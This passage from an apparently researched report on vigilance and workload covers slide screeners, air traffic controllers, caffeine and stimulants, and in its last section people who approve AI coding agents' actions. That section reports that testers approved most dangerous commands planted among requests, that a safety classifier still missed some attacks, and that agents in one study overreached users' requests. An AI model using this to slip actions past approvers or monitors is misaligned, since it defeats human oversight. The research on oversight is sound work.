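The last row compares 11 missed slides at the usual pace with 21 at the fastest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers also tripled both counts, because rechecking finds only about 30% of misses, and the difference then became statistically significant. But tripling the counts adds no evidence, so the original result is the one to use.

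The drop in abnormal findings is better supported, though the article's totals are inconsistent. At the fastest pace, the counts for each person add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%), but the summary gives 300 slides and 8.3%. Based on the individual counts, a drop this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

Abnormal findings can fall without more disease being missed. Among the slides that the cytotechnologists called atypical, the mildest kind of abnormality, 89 at the usual pace and 102 at the fastest came from women who tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Those were nearly the same proportion of the slides examined at each pace. Most of the drop was in atypical slides without a positive test, many of which may have been false alarms. The cytotechnologists said afterwards that they had raised their threshold for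 calling cells atypical and ignored subtle clues. The extra misses suggest that this stricter criterion made them dismiss some real abnormalities along with the doubtful ones.

They also disliked the work. Two of them used timers to keep up the pace, and sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they could not work like that routinely.

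The experiment is better evidence about pace than about long days, because time spent examining slides fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours. It also had no comparison group, and the fastest weeks always came last. Nobody seems to have tested the federal limit directly by comparing missed abnormalities before and after it took effect.

A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology nevertheless concluded that approved workloads were too high and might put women at risk (Elsheikh, 2015, in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists). The task force recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the federal method. Under that method, a slide counts as half if the screener passes it after viewing only the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if it also needs a full examination.

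This method gives about 66 slides a day for the Indiana figures at the usual pace and 83 at the fastest. Three experienced people therefore began to find fewer abnormalities at a pace well within a limit of 100. The recommended 70 falls between the two figures, but the study is not independent support for it, because Elsheikh both led the study and wrote up the recommendation. New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a limit of 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours, also over at least eight hours.

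Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower workload limit would be an improvement but would not ensure accuracy alone. Adding personal limits is a good idea in principle, but the checks used to set them provide little information. If a cytotechnologist examines 60 slides a day for 120 days and calls 90% of them negative, rechecking a tenth of the negatives means reviewing about 650 slides. If misses were as common as in Indiana at the usual pace, the recheck would find about three, and perhaps a few more because the sample must include women at higher risk. That is enough to reveal a serious problem, but too few to determine whether someone should examine 60 slides a day or 70.

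### Air traffic controllers

Limits for air traffic controllers are set in hours because the number of aircraft they handle depends on traffic. US federal rules have long prohibited tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row, except in an emergency, and required a full day off each week. In 2024, after a panel of sleep scientists reviewed controllers' fatigue, the Federal Aviation Administration announced that controllers would have ten hours off between shifts and twelve before a midnight shift. Britain's scheme has traditionally combined a ten-hour maximum with a limit of two hours' work before controllers have had 30 minutes of break. These rules change, so schedulers should check the current text before copying them.

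The American change drew on sleep research. Neither country seems to have measured whether controllers noticed more conflicts between aircraft after a limit took effect. Accident and incident rates can't measure this, because most overlooked conflicts never become accidents and many accidents have other causes.

The most recent measurements come from *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen controllers took a simple three-minute test, separate from their work, a total of 471 times before shifts, during breaks and after shifts. They pressed a button each time a signal appeared, which was every three seconds. After shifts they responded more slowly and had more lapses, defined as responses slower than half a second. They rarely missed a signal completely, whenever they were tested.

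This shows that a shift slows controllers even when they have scheduled breaks, but it is poor evidence about missed conflicts, because watching for a signal every three seconds is very different from watching for a rare one among dozens of aircraft. The controllers were also slower before their shifts than a laboratory group who had been awake for 20 hours. The researchers attribute this to accumulated fatigue, but age may also be a reason, since the controllers were 42 on average and the laboratory group 23.

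### Test drivers in automated cars

Test drivers who supervise self-driving cars are the closest existing case to watching reliable automation for a rare failure. Regulators have mostly focused on these drivers' licences, records and training, and have left working hours to the companies. A company can cap hours per day or minutes at the wheel, but no one seems to have published a comparison of how many failures drivers caught before and after such a cap.

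Time limits are not enough on their own, as the best-known failure shows. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after driving itself for 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Even a 20-minute cap, like the one for European baggage screeners, would not have ended the session in time.

The Uber crash shows that a test driver can stop watching the road long before reaching any plausible limit on hours, though a single crash can't show how often drivers miss failures. Uber had put two people in each car until some months before the crash, when it cut the crew to one. A second person, or a camera that detects when the driver looks away, addresses inattention more directly than a shorter day. To find out whether a shorter day also helps, a company could stage harmless failures on a closed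 track at the start and end of a shift and count how many the driver catches.

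## Caffeine and other stimulants

Many people who watch for rare errors at night already drink coffee to counter tiredness. An employer who sets their hours needs to know how much caffeine restores their ability to detect errors, and whether it lets them safely keep watching for longer.

### How caffeine works and how long it lasts

Adenosine builds up in the brain while a person is awake. It attaches to receptors on nerve cells and makes the cells less active, so the person becomes sleepier and less alert. Caffeine blocks two kinds of these receptors, A1 and A2A, which weakens adenosine's effect. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that blocking them increases the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, which keep people alert. Caffeine doesn't remove the adenosine, so it masks sleepiness without reducing the need for sleep.

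Caffeine levels in the blood peak between 15 minutes and two hours after a dose, according to *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Dietary Supplements on Cognitive Performance*. Caffeine's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, is usually about five hours, but it varies a good deal between people, and smoking shortens it. A serving of cola contains about 32 mg, an ordinary cup of coffee contains about 80 mg, and a large coffee from a coffee shop can contain more than 300 mg.

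### Whether caffeine slows the decline

Caffeine could raise a watcher's hit rate throughout a session or only slow its decline. Suppose the vial inspector's hit rate normally falls from 80% to 65% during a session. If caffeine adds five points throughout, the rate falls from 85% to 70%. If caffeine only slows the decline, the rate might fall from 80% to 70%. In both cases the final rate is five points higher than usual, a third of the 15 points normally lost, so a test given only at the end wouldn't distinguish the two effects.

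The difference matters for planning breaks. In the first case, the inspector still loses 15 points during the session, so a break that restores all of them is as useful as it would be without caffeine. In the second case, a break can restore only 10 points, so the employer has some reason to lengthen the session.

The evidence favours the first case. *Stimulant drugs and vigilance performance* (Koelega, 1993) reviewed experiments that compared stimulants with a placebo or with no drug. The table omits benefits that appeared only under special conditions, such as in one part of a test.

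| Drug | Comparisons in which people detected more overall | Comparisons in which the drug reduced the decline in hits |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 14 of 23 | 1 of 7 |
| Amphetamine | 5 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| Nicotine | 11 of 17 | 5 of 7 |

The one caffeine experiment that showed an effect on the decline in performance over time had mixed results. On a clock test like Mackworth's, 250 mg prevented the decline, but 500 mg made performance worse 45 minutes after the dose and better two hours later.

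There are only seven comparisons, and a change in the rate of decline is harder to detect than a change in the overall level, because researchers have to compare the drug's effect early and late in the watch, using only part of the data for each estimate. Some of the experiments may therefore have missed a real effect. Caffeine may also do more to prevent slowing than to prevent misses. Two experiments in the review found that it reduced slowing, one during four hours of watching a pair of lights and the other in the second half of a 40-minute test, especially after only five hours in bed.

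False alarms hardly changed with any of the drugs, but the extra hits could still come from a looser criterion instead of better sensitivity. In many of these tests, people make too few false alarms for a change of criterion to show, which is the weakness Thomson and colleagues identified.

### Caffeine in rested people

Fine and colleagues (1994) tested rested military volunteers with a task that resembled watching a radar screen. For two hours they watched for a faint dot that appeared somewhere on the screen for two seconds about once a minute. The volunteers performed better after 200 mg of caffeine than after a placebo.

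Caffeine doses as low as 32 mg can help. Koelega describes a 1987 experiment by Lieberman and colleagues in which 20 men listened for an hour to tones, 2% of which differed in length from the rest. The men detected more of these odd tones after any of four doses from 32 to 256 mg, and their false alarms did not change. Caffeine did not increase the same men's hits on a five-minute visual test that sped up whenever they answered correctly.

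Caffeine can help even on a short watch. In *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress* (2000), Temple and colleagues used a demanding 12-minute task that reproduced the decline in performance and the stress of much longer tasks. Caffeine improved performance but did not make the task less stressful. The researchers took their results as support for resource depletion, but the caffeine result is weak support for it, because a drug that makes people more alert should also help if they miss targets because their minds wander.

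*Effects of caffeine use and ingestion on a protracted visual vigilance task* (Loke and Meliska, 1984) reports an experiment in which caffeine had no effect. Twenty-four students took 195 mg of caffeine, 325 mg or a placebo and then watched for changes in the speed of a signal crossing a screen. *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance* (Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues, 1997) attributes the result to the task. Targets made up 22% of the items and students found about 90% of them, so there was little monotony and little room to improve. Timing may also have contributed, because the 90-minute test began five minutes after the dose, before the caffeine had taken full effect.

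### Staying alert and detecting rare targets

A person can be quick to react and still overlook a rare target. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish alertness, a general readiness to respond to anything, from vigilance, which is directed at particular rare events. Caffeine might improve alertness without doing much for vigilance.

Sanchis, Blasco and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of caffeine intake and exercise intensity on executive and arousal vigilance*, measured both kinds of vigilance in one task. Twenty-four young men who took little caffeine pedalled an exercise bicycle for about 34 minutes while responding to arrows on a screen. They had to press a special button when the central arrow was slightly out of place, which happened on a fifth of the trials. On another fifth, a running counter appeared and they had to stop it as fast as they could. Each man did the task six times, at both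 light and moderate effort after 5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight (about 370 mg on average), a placebo or nothing.

Caffeine shortened the average time to stop the counter to 402 milliseconds, from 416 with the placebo or nothing. At moderate effort, it also reduced the share of very slow responses to 1.1%, from 2.2% with the placebo. Over the session, sensitivity to the misplaced arrows (A′) fell and the criterion became stricter, but caffeine did not change these trends or the average level of either measure.

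For someone inspecting X-ray images or commands, the arrow result is more relevant than a gain of 14 milliseconds. But it is only moderate evidence that caffeine doesn't help detection, because pedalling is itself arousing and may have left little for caffeine to add. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Sanchis and colleagues cite, cyclists who took 100 mg of caffeine during a two-and-a-half-hour ride responded faster, had better sensitivity and were more willing to report targets. Their performance still declined over time, as it did without caffeine.

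Caffeine increases hits in some tasks, but less reliably than it improves speed. Nobody has shown that it helps professionals who inspect items at their own pace. Van Bergen, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Caffeine effects of a cup of coffee on vigilance and attention* that it is unclear whether the effects found in simple laboratory tasks carry over to realistic work with several tasks at once.

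### Caffeine after lost sleep

The best-known trial in sleep-deprived people took place during "Hell Week", the hardest part of US Navy SEAL training. Lieberman and colleagues published it in 2002, and Tharion and colleagues' technical report gives a fuller account. Sixty-eight trainees had slept for an hour and a half in about 72 hours of physical training. They took 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo, without knowing which. An hour later, they spent 15 minutes searching for the same kind of faint dot that Fine and colleagues had used.

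All the groups detected fewer dots than before the week began. The loss was smaller with 300 mg than with the placebo, even eight to ten hours after the dose. The 300 mg group's responses had also slowed less. According to the report's summary, 200 mg improved visual vigilance too, but in the detailed results that group did not differ reliably from any other. With only 13 to 16 people in each group, the trial is too small to show whether 300 mg is better than 200 mg.

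Caffeine did not improve marksmanship or the response to tones from a wrist monitor. The tone result means little, because 12 monitors recorded nothing and fewer than half of all the monitors still worked after three and a half hours. They probably failed because the trainees had been in the sea.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis combined this trial with six others in military personnel who had lost sleep. On vigilance and response tests, people who took caffeine did better than those who took a placebo by 0.73 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on caffeine did better than about 77% of the placebo group. The result combines hits, lapses and response times, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the lost detection caffeine restored.

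The interval around the estimate is also too narrow. Two of the seven trials appear to describe the same 20 soldiers, since the number of men, their average age and the doses all match. The analysis also seems to count several measures from one trial as if each came from different people. This would make the results look more consistent than they are, though it wouldn't by itself create a false benefit.

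*Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods* (Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues, 2014) is one report on those 20 soldiers, who stayed awake for three nights and slept four hours each afternoon. Those who took four 200 mg doses of caffeine every 24 hours reacted faster and stayed more vigilant than those on a placebo. But 800 mg is twice the daily amount that health agencies usually consider safe for adults, so an employer could not recommend this regime.

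A more recent trial in the meta-analysis, by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues (2023), was closer to an ordinary night shift. They gave 32 air force employees 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo at midnight, after about 17 hours awake, and tested them until 8 a.m. The result was broadly in line with those of the other trials, but the meta-analysis used only the number of lapses on a reaction test, which is weak evidence of how well people detect rare targets.

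Caffeine again seems to improve speed more than accuracy. In another of the trials, riflemen who had been awake for 22 hours engaged targets at their normal speed again after caffeine but did not shoot more precisely. Wang and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review that concluded caffeine can reduce errors among shift workers, though it found no evidence about injuries. *Effects of Nutritional Interventions on Accuracy and Reaction Time*, a different meta-analysis, studied mental fatigue rather than lost sleep and found no overall effect of caffeine on speed or accuracy. Caffeine may therefore help most when people are short of sleep, which fits how it acts on adenosine.

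### Relief from withdrawal

People who take caffeine every day may develop more adenosine receptors. Without their usual coffee they feel worse than people who never drink it, and a new dose may only return them to normal. For example, inspectors might find 80% of cracked vials with their usual morning coffee and 75% without it. A trial that makes them all abstain overnight and then gives half of them coffee would show a gain of five percentage points, but the coffee would only have restored their usual performance.

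Some evidence supports this objection. Koelega describes a trial in which young men took 250 mg of caffeine twice a day and quickly became less responsive to it. In Loke and Meliska's experiment, heavy users of caffeine detected fewer targets and made more false alarms than light users. Withdrawal could explain that difference, but heavy users may also differ from light users in sleep or temperament.

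Several findings suggest that relief from withdrawal can't fully explain caffeine's benefits. In Lieberman and colleagues' experiment with tones, men who usually took less than 60 mg a day benefited as much as those who took more than 300 mg. The men in Sanchis and colleagues' study averaged only 12 mg a day, yet caffeine sped up their reactions. The naval trainees had as little caffeine in their saliva before Hell Week as they did just before the dose, so they were probably not in withdrawal when they took it.

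*Effects of caffeine on vigilance performance in introvert and extraovert noncoffee drinkers* tested 90 women who did not drink coffee. They had higher sensitivity (d′) after coffee with about 140 mg of caffeine than after a similar drink without caffeine. But some may have regularly drunk tea or cola, so the result doesn't completely rule out relief from caffeine withdrawal as the explanation.

Caffeine seems to have an effect beyond relieving withdrawal, but trials that make regular users abstain probably exaggerate what an extra cup would do for them at work. An employer who wants to measure the benefit should compare extra caffeine with people's usual intake. Stopping regular users from having coffee during a shift would also be unwise, because withdrawal might make them miss more errors.

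### Amphetamine and modafinil

Mackworth's trial of amphetamine is now mainly of historical interest. According to Koelega's summary, 24 men took 10 mg of the drug one hour before a two-hour watch on the clock test. It largely prevented the usual decline in performance and improved accuracy much more than speed, but the men did no better than they normally did when fresh. They preferred working with the drug. Mackworth published no statistical tests, but later experiments often found the same effect on the decline.

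On this evidence amphetamine does more than caffeine to keep detection from falling. Like the telephone message in his other test, it suggests that watchers have capacity to spare, although a stimulant could also compensate for a real loss. No employer should act on the result, because amphetamine is addictive and can have serious side effects. (Nicotine has the same drawback of addiction, despite its good results in Koelega's review.)

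Modafinil is a newer prescription drug used mainly for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes small studies of sleep-deprived pilots. In one, ten pilots took 100 mg doses during 37 hours awake and rated themselves more alert and confident. These ratings don't show that the pilots would have noticed rare signals more often, and greater confidence could be harmful if detection hadn't improved.

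Modafinil can cause headaches, nausea and insomnia. It is unsuitable for some people and interacts with some medicines, including hormonal contraceptives. Al-Shargie and colleagues want more research on reducing its side effects before anyone approves it for healthy people in everyday settings.

Even a safer drug would raise ethical problems. Workers can't freely refuse a drug if their manager decides who gets shifts and promotions, and those who can't take it may have to reveal a pregnancy or an illness to explain why. Workers would also bear the side effects and lost sleep so that their employer could get extra hours of work. A doctor may prescribe modafinil to a worker who needs it, but a schedule should never depend on anyone taking it.

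The same objection applies to caffeine, though less strongly. Offering coffee in the break room is harmless, but setting hours that people can manage only with caffeine is unfair to those who avoid it because of anxiety, heart trouble or pregnancy.

### Later sleep and sensible use

Caffeine's long action is useful at work but harmful at bedtime. The amount left in the body is roughly:

caffeine left = dose ÷ 2ⁿ

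Here n is the number of half-lives since the dose. If a night worker takes 300 mg at 2 a.m. and goes to bed seven hours later, at 9 a.m., a half-life of five hours gives an n of 1.4. About 114 mg remains, more than in a cup of coffee. Tharion and colleagues give a longer half-life of eight to ten hours, and with a half-life of nine hours, about 175 mg would remain at bedtime. With a five-hour half-life, a dose of 100 mg at 11 p.m. would leave only about 25 mg at 9 a.m.

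Caffeine still active at bedtime can delay and shorten sleep. Many night workers already have difficulty sleeping during the day, and losing more sleep could make them miss more errors on the next shift. If they then take more caffeine to compensate, they may sleep even less. A one-night trial can't measure these effects on later shifts, so short trials probably overstate the benefit of routine caffeine use.

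Larger doses can also make people anxious. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 400 mg increased soldiers' anxiety without improving their close-quarters shooting. For someone who tolerates caffeine, 100 to 200 mg early in an occasional night shift seems a reasonable supplement. It should help most when they are short of sleep and have not already had their usual caffeine.

A scheduled break is a good time to take caffeine. In *Effects of coffee on driving performance during prolonged simulated highway driving* (Mets, Baas and colleagues, 2012), 24 rested volunteers drove a simulator for two hours, took a 15-minute break and then drove for another two hours. They weaved less after coffee with 80 mg of caffeine than after decaffeinated coffee, so caffeine helped more than the break alone. The study measured steering, and the benefit for detecting rare events may be smaller or absent.

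Caffeine and other stimulants do not justify a longer session or a longer working day. Caffeine does not reliably stop detection from falling as a watch goes on, and even the naval trainees who took 300 mg detected fewer dots than they had before they lost sleep. A supervisor should set hours and breaks that are safe for someone who takes no caffeine, and treat any benefit from it as an extra margin of safety.

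## What is known about people who approve AI agents' actions

Psychologists have studied radar operators, inspectors and baggage screeners for decades, but have only begun to study approvers, the people who allow or refuse the actions that an AI agent proposes. Most of the evidence on approvers dates from 2026, and the most striking figures come from a company that was arguing for replacing most approvals with an automatic check.

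### What an approver does

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads and edits files, runs tests and perhaps installs software. Before some of these steps, it stops and displays the command it is about to run, which the programmer allows or refuses. Nearly every command is harmless, but a rare one would wipe a database or publish a password.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving AI agents' actions and surveyed another 115. Participants considered how much an action could affect, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they checked an action also depended on their trust in the agent and on time pressure. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be tired of answering.

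Even a well-rested approver can't judge some requests from what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the study's 290 problem reports. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had let actions through automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

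### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, hired them through a research vendor to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

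Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, where a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped. The rest of the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

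| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed (second row). People who saw only a few doubtful requests might catch more, but the experiment did not test that.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

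### From 17% to 5%

This looks like a vigilance decrement and is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic does not give the size of each group, but even if the late group had only 100 testers, a 12-point gap would be about four times its standard error.

It is less certain that individual testers get worse. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. Testers who approve everything without reading also get through more requests, so they may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request. The airport field study had a similar problem with task load.

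The figures are also hard to turn into a working schedule. Anthropic counted requests, not minutes, and 50 requests could take 20 minutes or a whole morning. Nobody in the experiment was assigned a break, so the results can't be used to calculate how much of any lost performance a break restores.

For a scheduler, the testers' low refusal rate at the start matters more than its later decline. If rest had kept them all at the initial 17% (a restored share of 1), they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have approved five out of six. Rest breaks could at best solve a small part of this problem, because most testers missed the command even when they had only just started.

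People working on their own projects might be more careful. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Subtler commands would presumably have fooled more of them.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) readily accepts that people stop reading requests, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison wants independent confirmation of a separate claim in the announcement, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

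### Approval rates in ordinary use

In everyday work, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people read plans but click through individual requests.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show this by itself. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, an approver who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The figure for plans is also ambiguous, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. Still, plans arrive less often and give the approver something to think about, so asking people to approve plans seems a promising way to get their attention.

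The 3% of requests that users refuse can serve as a rough false alarm rate, since nearly all requests are harmless. Combined with the testers' hit rates, it gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.93 early in a session and 0.24 after 50 requests. By then, a tester was hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary user is to refuse a request of any kind. The two rates come from different people in different settings, so these values are only a guide. But people who miss obviously dangerous commands this often are probably not reading them. It is therefore more likely that their attention lapses or they are deliberately saving effort than that they can no longer tell good commands from bad.

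Many users no longer answer permission requests at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point chosen that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer).

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

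### When people refuse more

Approvers are not always careless. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, one relied on an automatic reviewer, and one set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

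The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, judging by the published counts. People who judged every action blocked about 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The automatic reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the group with standing rules, so people who judged every action blocked at least as many as it did.

Bad actions were common in Yan's simulation, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Overreaching actions made up 39% of the total, so participants had good reason to expect them. Participants also had nothing else to do, saw few requests and had practised on examples beforehand. The experiment didn't separate the effects of these conditions, but it shows that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well for a short time when bad ones are common.

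Standing rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them approved more overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the agent asked.

### Seven months of code review

Some approvers review an agent's finished code instead of its individual commands. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, submitting 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest tenth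 of reviews than in their earliest tenth.

Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, with reviewers having seen so much acceptable code from agents that they inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have kept commenting as much.

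That argument is weak, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Reviews also took longer to arrive, a median of 13.5 hours after submission compared with 3.9 earlier, but that time was mostly spent waiting rather than reading.

A change over months calls for a different remedy from a decline within a session, because a 15-minute break won't undo seven months of growing trust. Yu and colleagues suggest two measures that have little to do with session length: sharing out reviews so that no one person handles too many from agents, and checking long runs of approvals.

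### How approving differs from watching

Unlike a radar operator, who does nothing until a signal appears, an approver has to answer every request, and the answer is nearly always the same. The closest laboratory task is the digit test, in which pressing the key becomes a habit and people find it hard to hold back when a 3 appears. A three-minute film seemed to help people in that test, which is some reason to expect that short breaks would help approvers too. However, the test differs from approval work in that the digits appear at a fixed pace and a 3 is easy to recognise.

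A command normally stays on the screen until the approver decides, so an approver whose attention lapses can take a few seconds longer. Mammogram readers can do the same, and their cancer detection barely fell over 200 cases. If momentary inattention were the whole problem, approvers should hold up equally well, but Anthropic's testers evidently did not take the extra time.

Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory offers a better explanation because it predicts that people withdraw effort from work that offers too little reward. Approvers who read carefully almost never find a problem, and the agent sits idle while they read. Clicking "approve" ends the delay immediately. The theory also predicts that testers would speed up as they caught fewer problems, but Anthropic published no response times, so its results can't be used to check this.

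Requests also interrupt other work. A programmer who is writing an email when the agent stops has to recall the task, judge the command and then return to the email. These interruptions make approving harder, but they also mean the programmer already changes task dozens of times a day, so adding formal rotation may achieve little. Someone who handles a queue of requests from many agents all day is much more like a baggage screener at a busy checkpoint, but none of these studies followed people who approve requests full-time.

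Approvers often have to judge what counts as a target. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which otherwise relies on a simulation of a tiring reviewer, people labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Two competent engineers may disagree about whether an agent should delete an old backup, whereas whether an X-ray image contains a gun is a matter of fact. To measure approvers' hit rates, an employer therefore needs to plant commands that everyone agrees are dangerous.

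### Judges before lunch

The best-known evidence that breaks change yes-or-no decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Levav interprets the decline as a drift towards the status quo, which for a parole board means keeping the prisoner in jail (*How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, Columbia Business School). The study couldn't separate the effect of rest from that of food.

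If tired people default to the easy answer, approvers would be in a worse position than judges, because the easy answer for an approver is yes. But the parole result is much weaker than its fame suggests. *Rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (Mind Hacks, 2016) points to a published reply arguing that the order of cases was not random. If weaker cases tend to come just before a break, the approval rate will fall even if the judges are not tired.

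Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show how scheduling could produce the same pattern. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones. Suppose a favourable ruling takes eight minutes, an unfavourable one takes five, and six minutes remain before lunch. A judge who wants to finish on time will start only a case that looks likely to fail, so the last ruling before lunch will nearly always be a refusal. Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect of fatigue, though a smaller effect is still possible.

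### Nurses before and after a break

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who use a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. Callers reach nurses in an essentially random order, which removes the main weakness of the parole study. The researchers also fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data. They expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to give higher ratings to be safe.

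One comparison used 4,940 calls from busy periods before and after a gap of 8 to 40 minutes. The other compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just arrived, when both groups were working in the early afternoon. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses for just over half an hour.

Neither comparison showed decision fatigue. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The comparison around breaks had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a change of a fifth of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. People may also have spent some of the gaps doing paperwork instead of resting.

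These results make it unlikely that every long run of decisions wears people down, but they don't show whether approving agents' actions does. The nurses handled about 21 calls in a shift and had to talk to each caller, which makes it hard to decide without paying attention, while an approver can decide on a request in a second. The study also measured how ratings changed, not whether nurses missed emergencies.

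The Swedish study also shows how employers could misread their own logs when looking for fatigue. In earlier data from the same service, the researchers found that ratings varied with the time of day in a way that looked like decision fatigue, but different kinds of patients call at different hours, which could also explain the pattern. An agent's requests may likewise be riskier at the end of a task than at the beginning, so a plot of approvals by hour is weak evidence of fatigue.

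### Breaks and shifts, or a classifier

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents weakens the attention and skill that people need to oversee them. They want employers to enforce breaks, divide long or high-stakes oversight into shifts and rotate people between tasks. One form of rotation is to do the same work without AI for a while, which would also keep up the person's skills. Enforced breaks don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

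Mitchell and colleagues support these proposals with research on automation and attention, but not with a trial. They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another is that better tools will be enough, to which they reply that no interface can fully prevent fatigue from long sessions.

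Better tools may help people who approve agents' actions more than rest does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while they missed hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, and a well-rested person who runs the same checks will miss the same defects.

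Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and sending people on a break, to another duty or to retraining when they miss one. This rule would need careful adjustment. By Anthropic's figures, even an approver at the start of a session misses five out of six planted commands, so the rule would send nearly everyone away after the first test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

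Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's response is to have a classifier handle routine approvals instead. The classifier hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had devised to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

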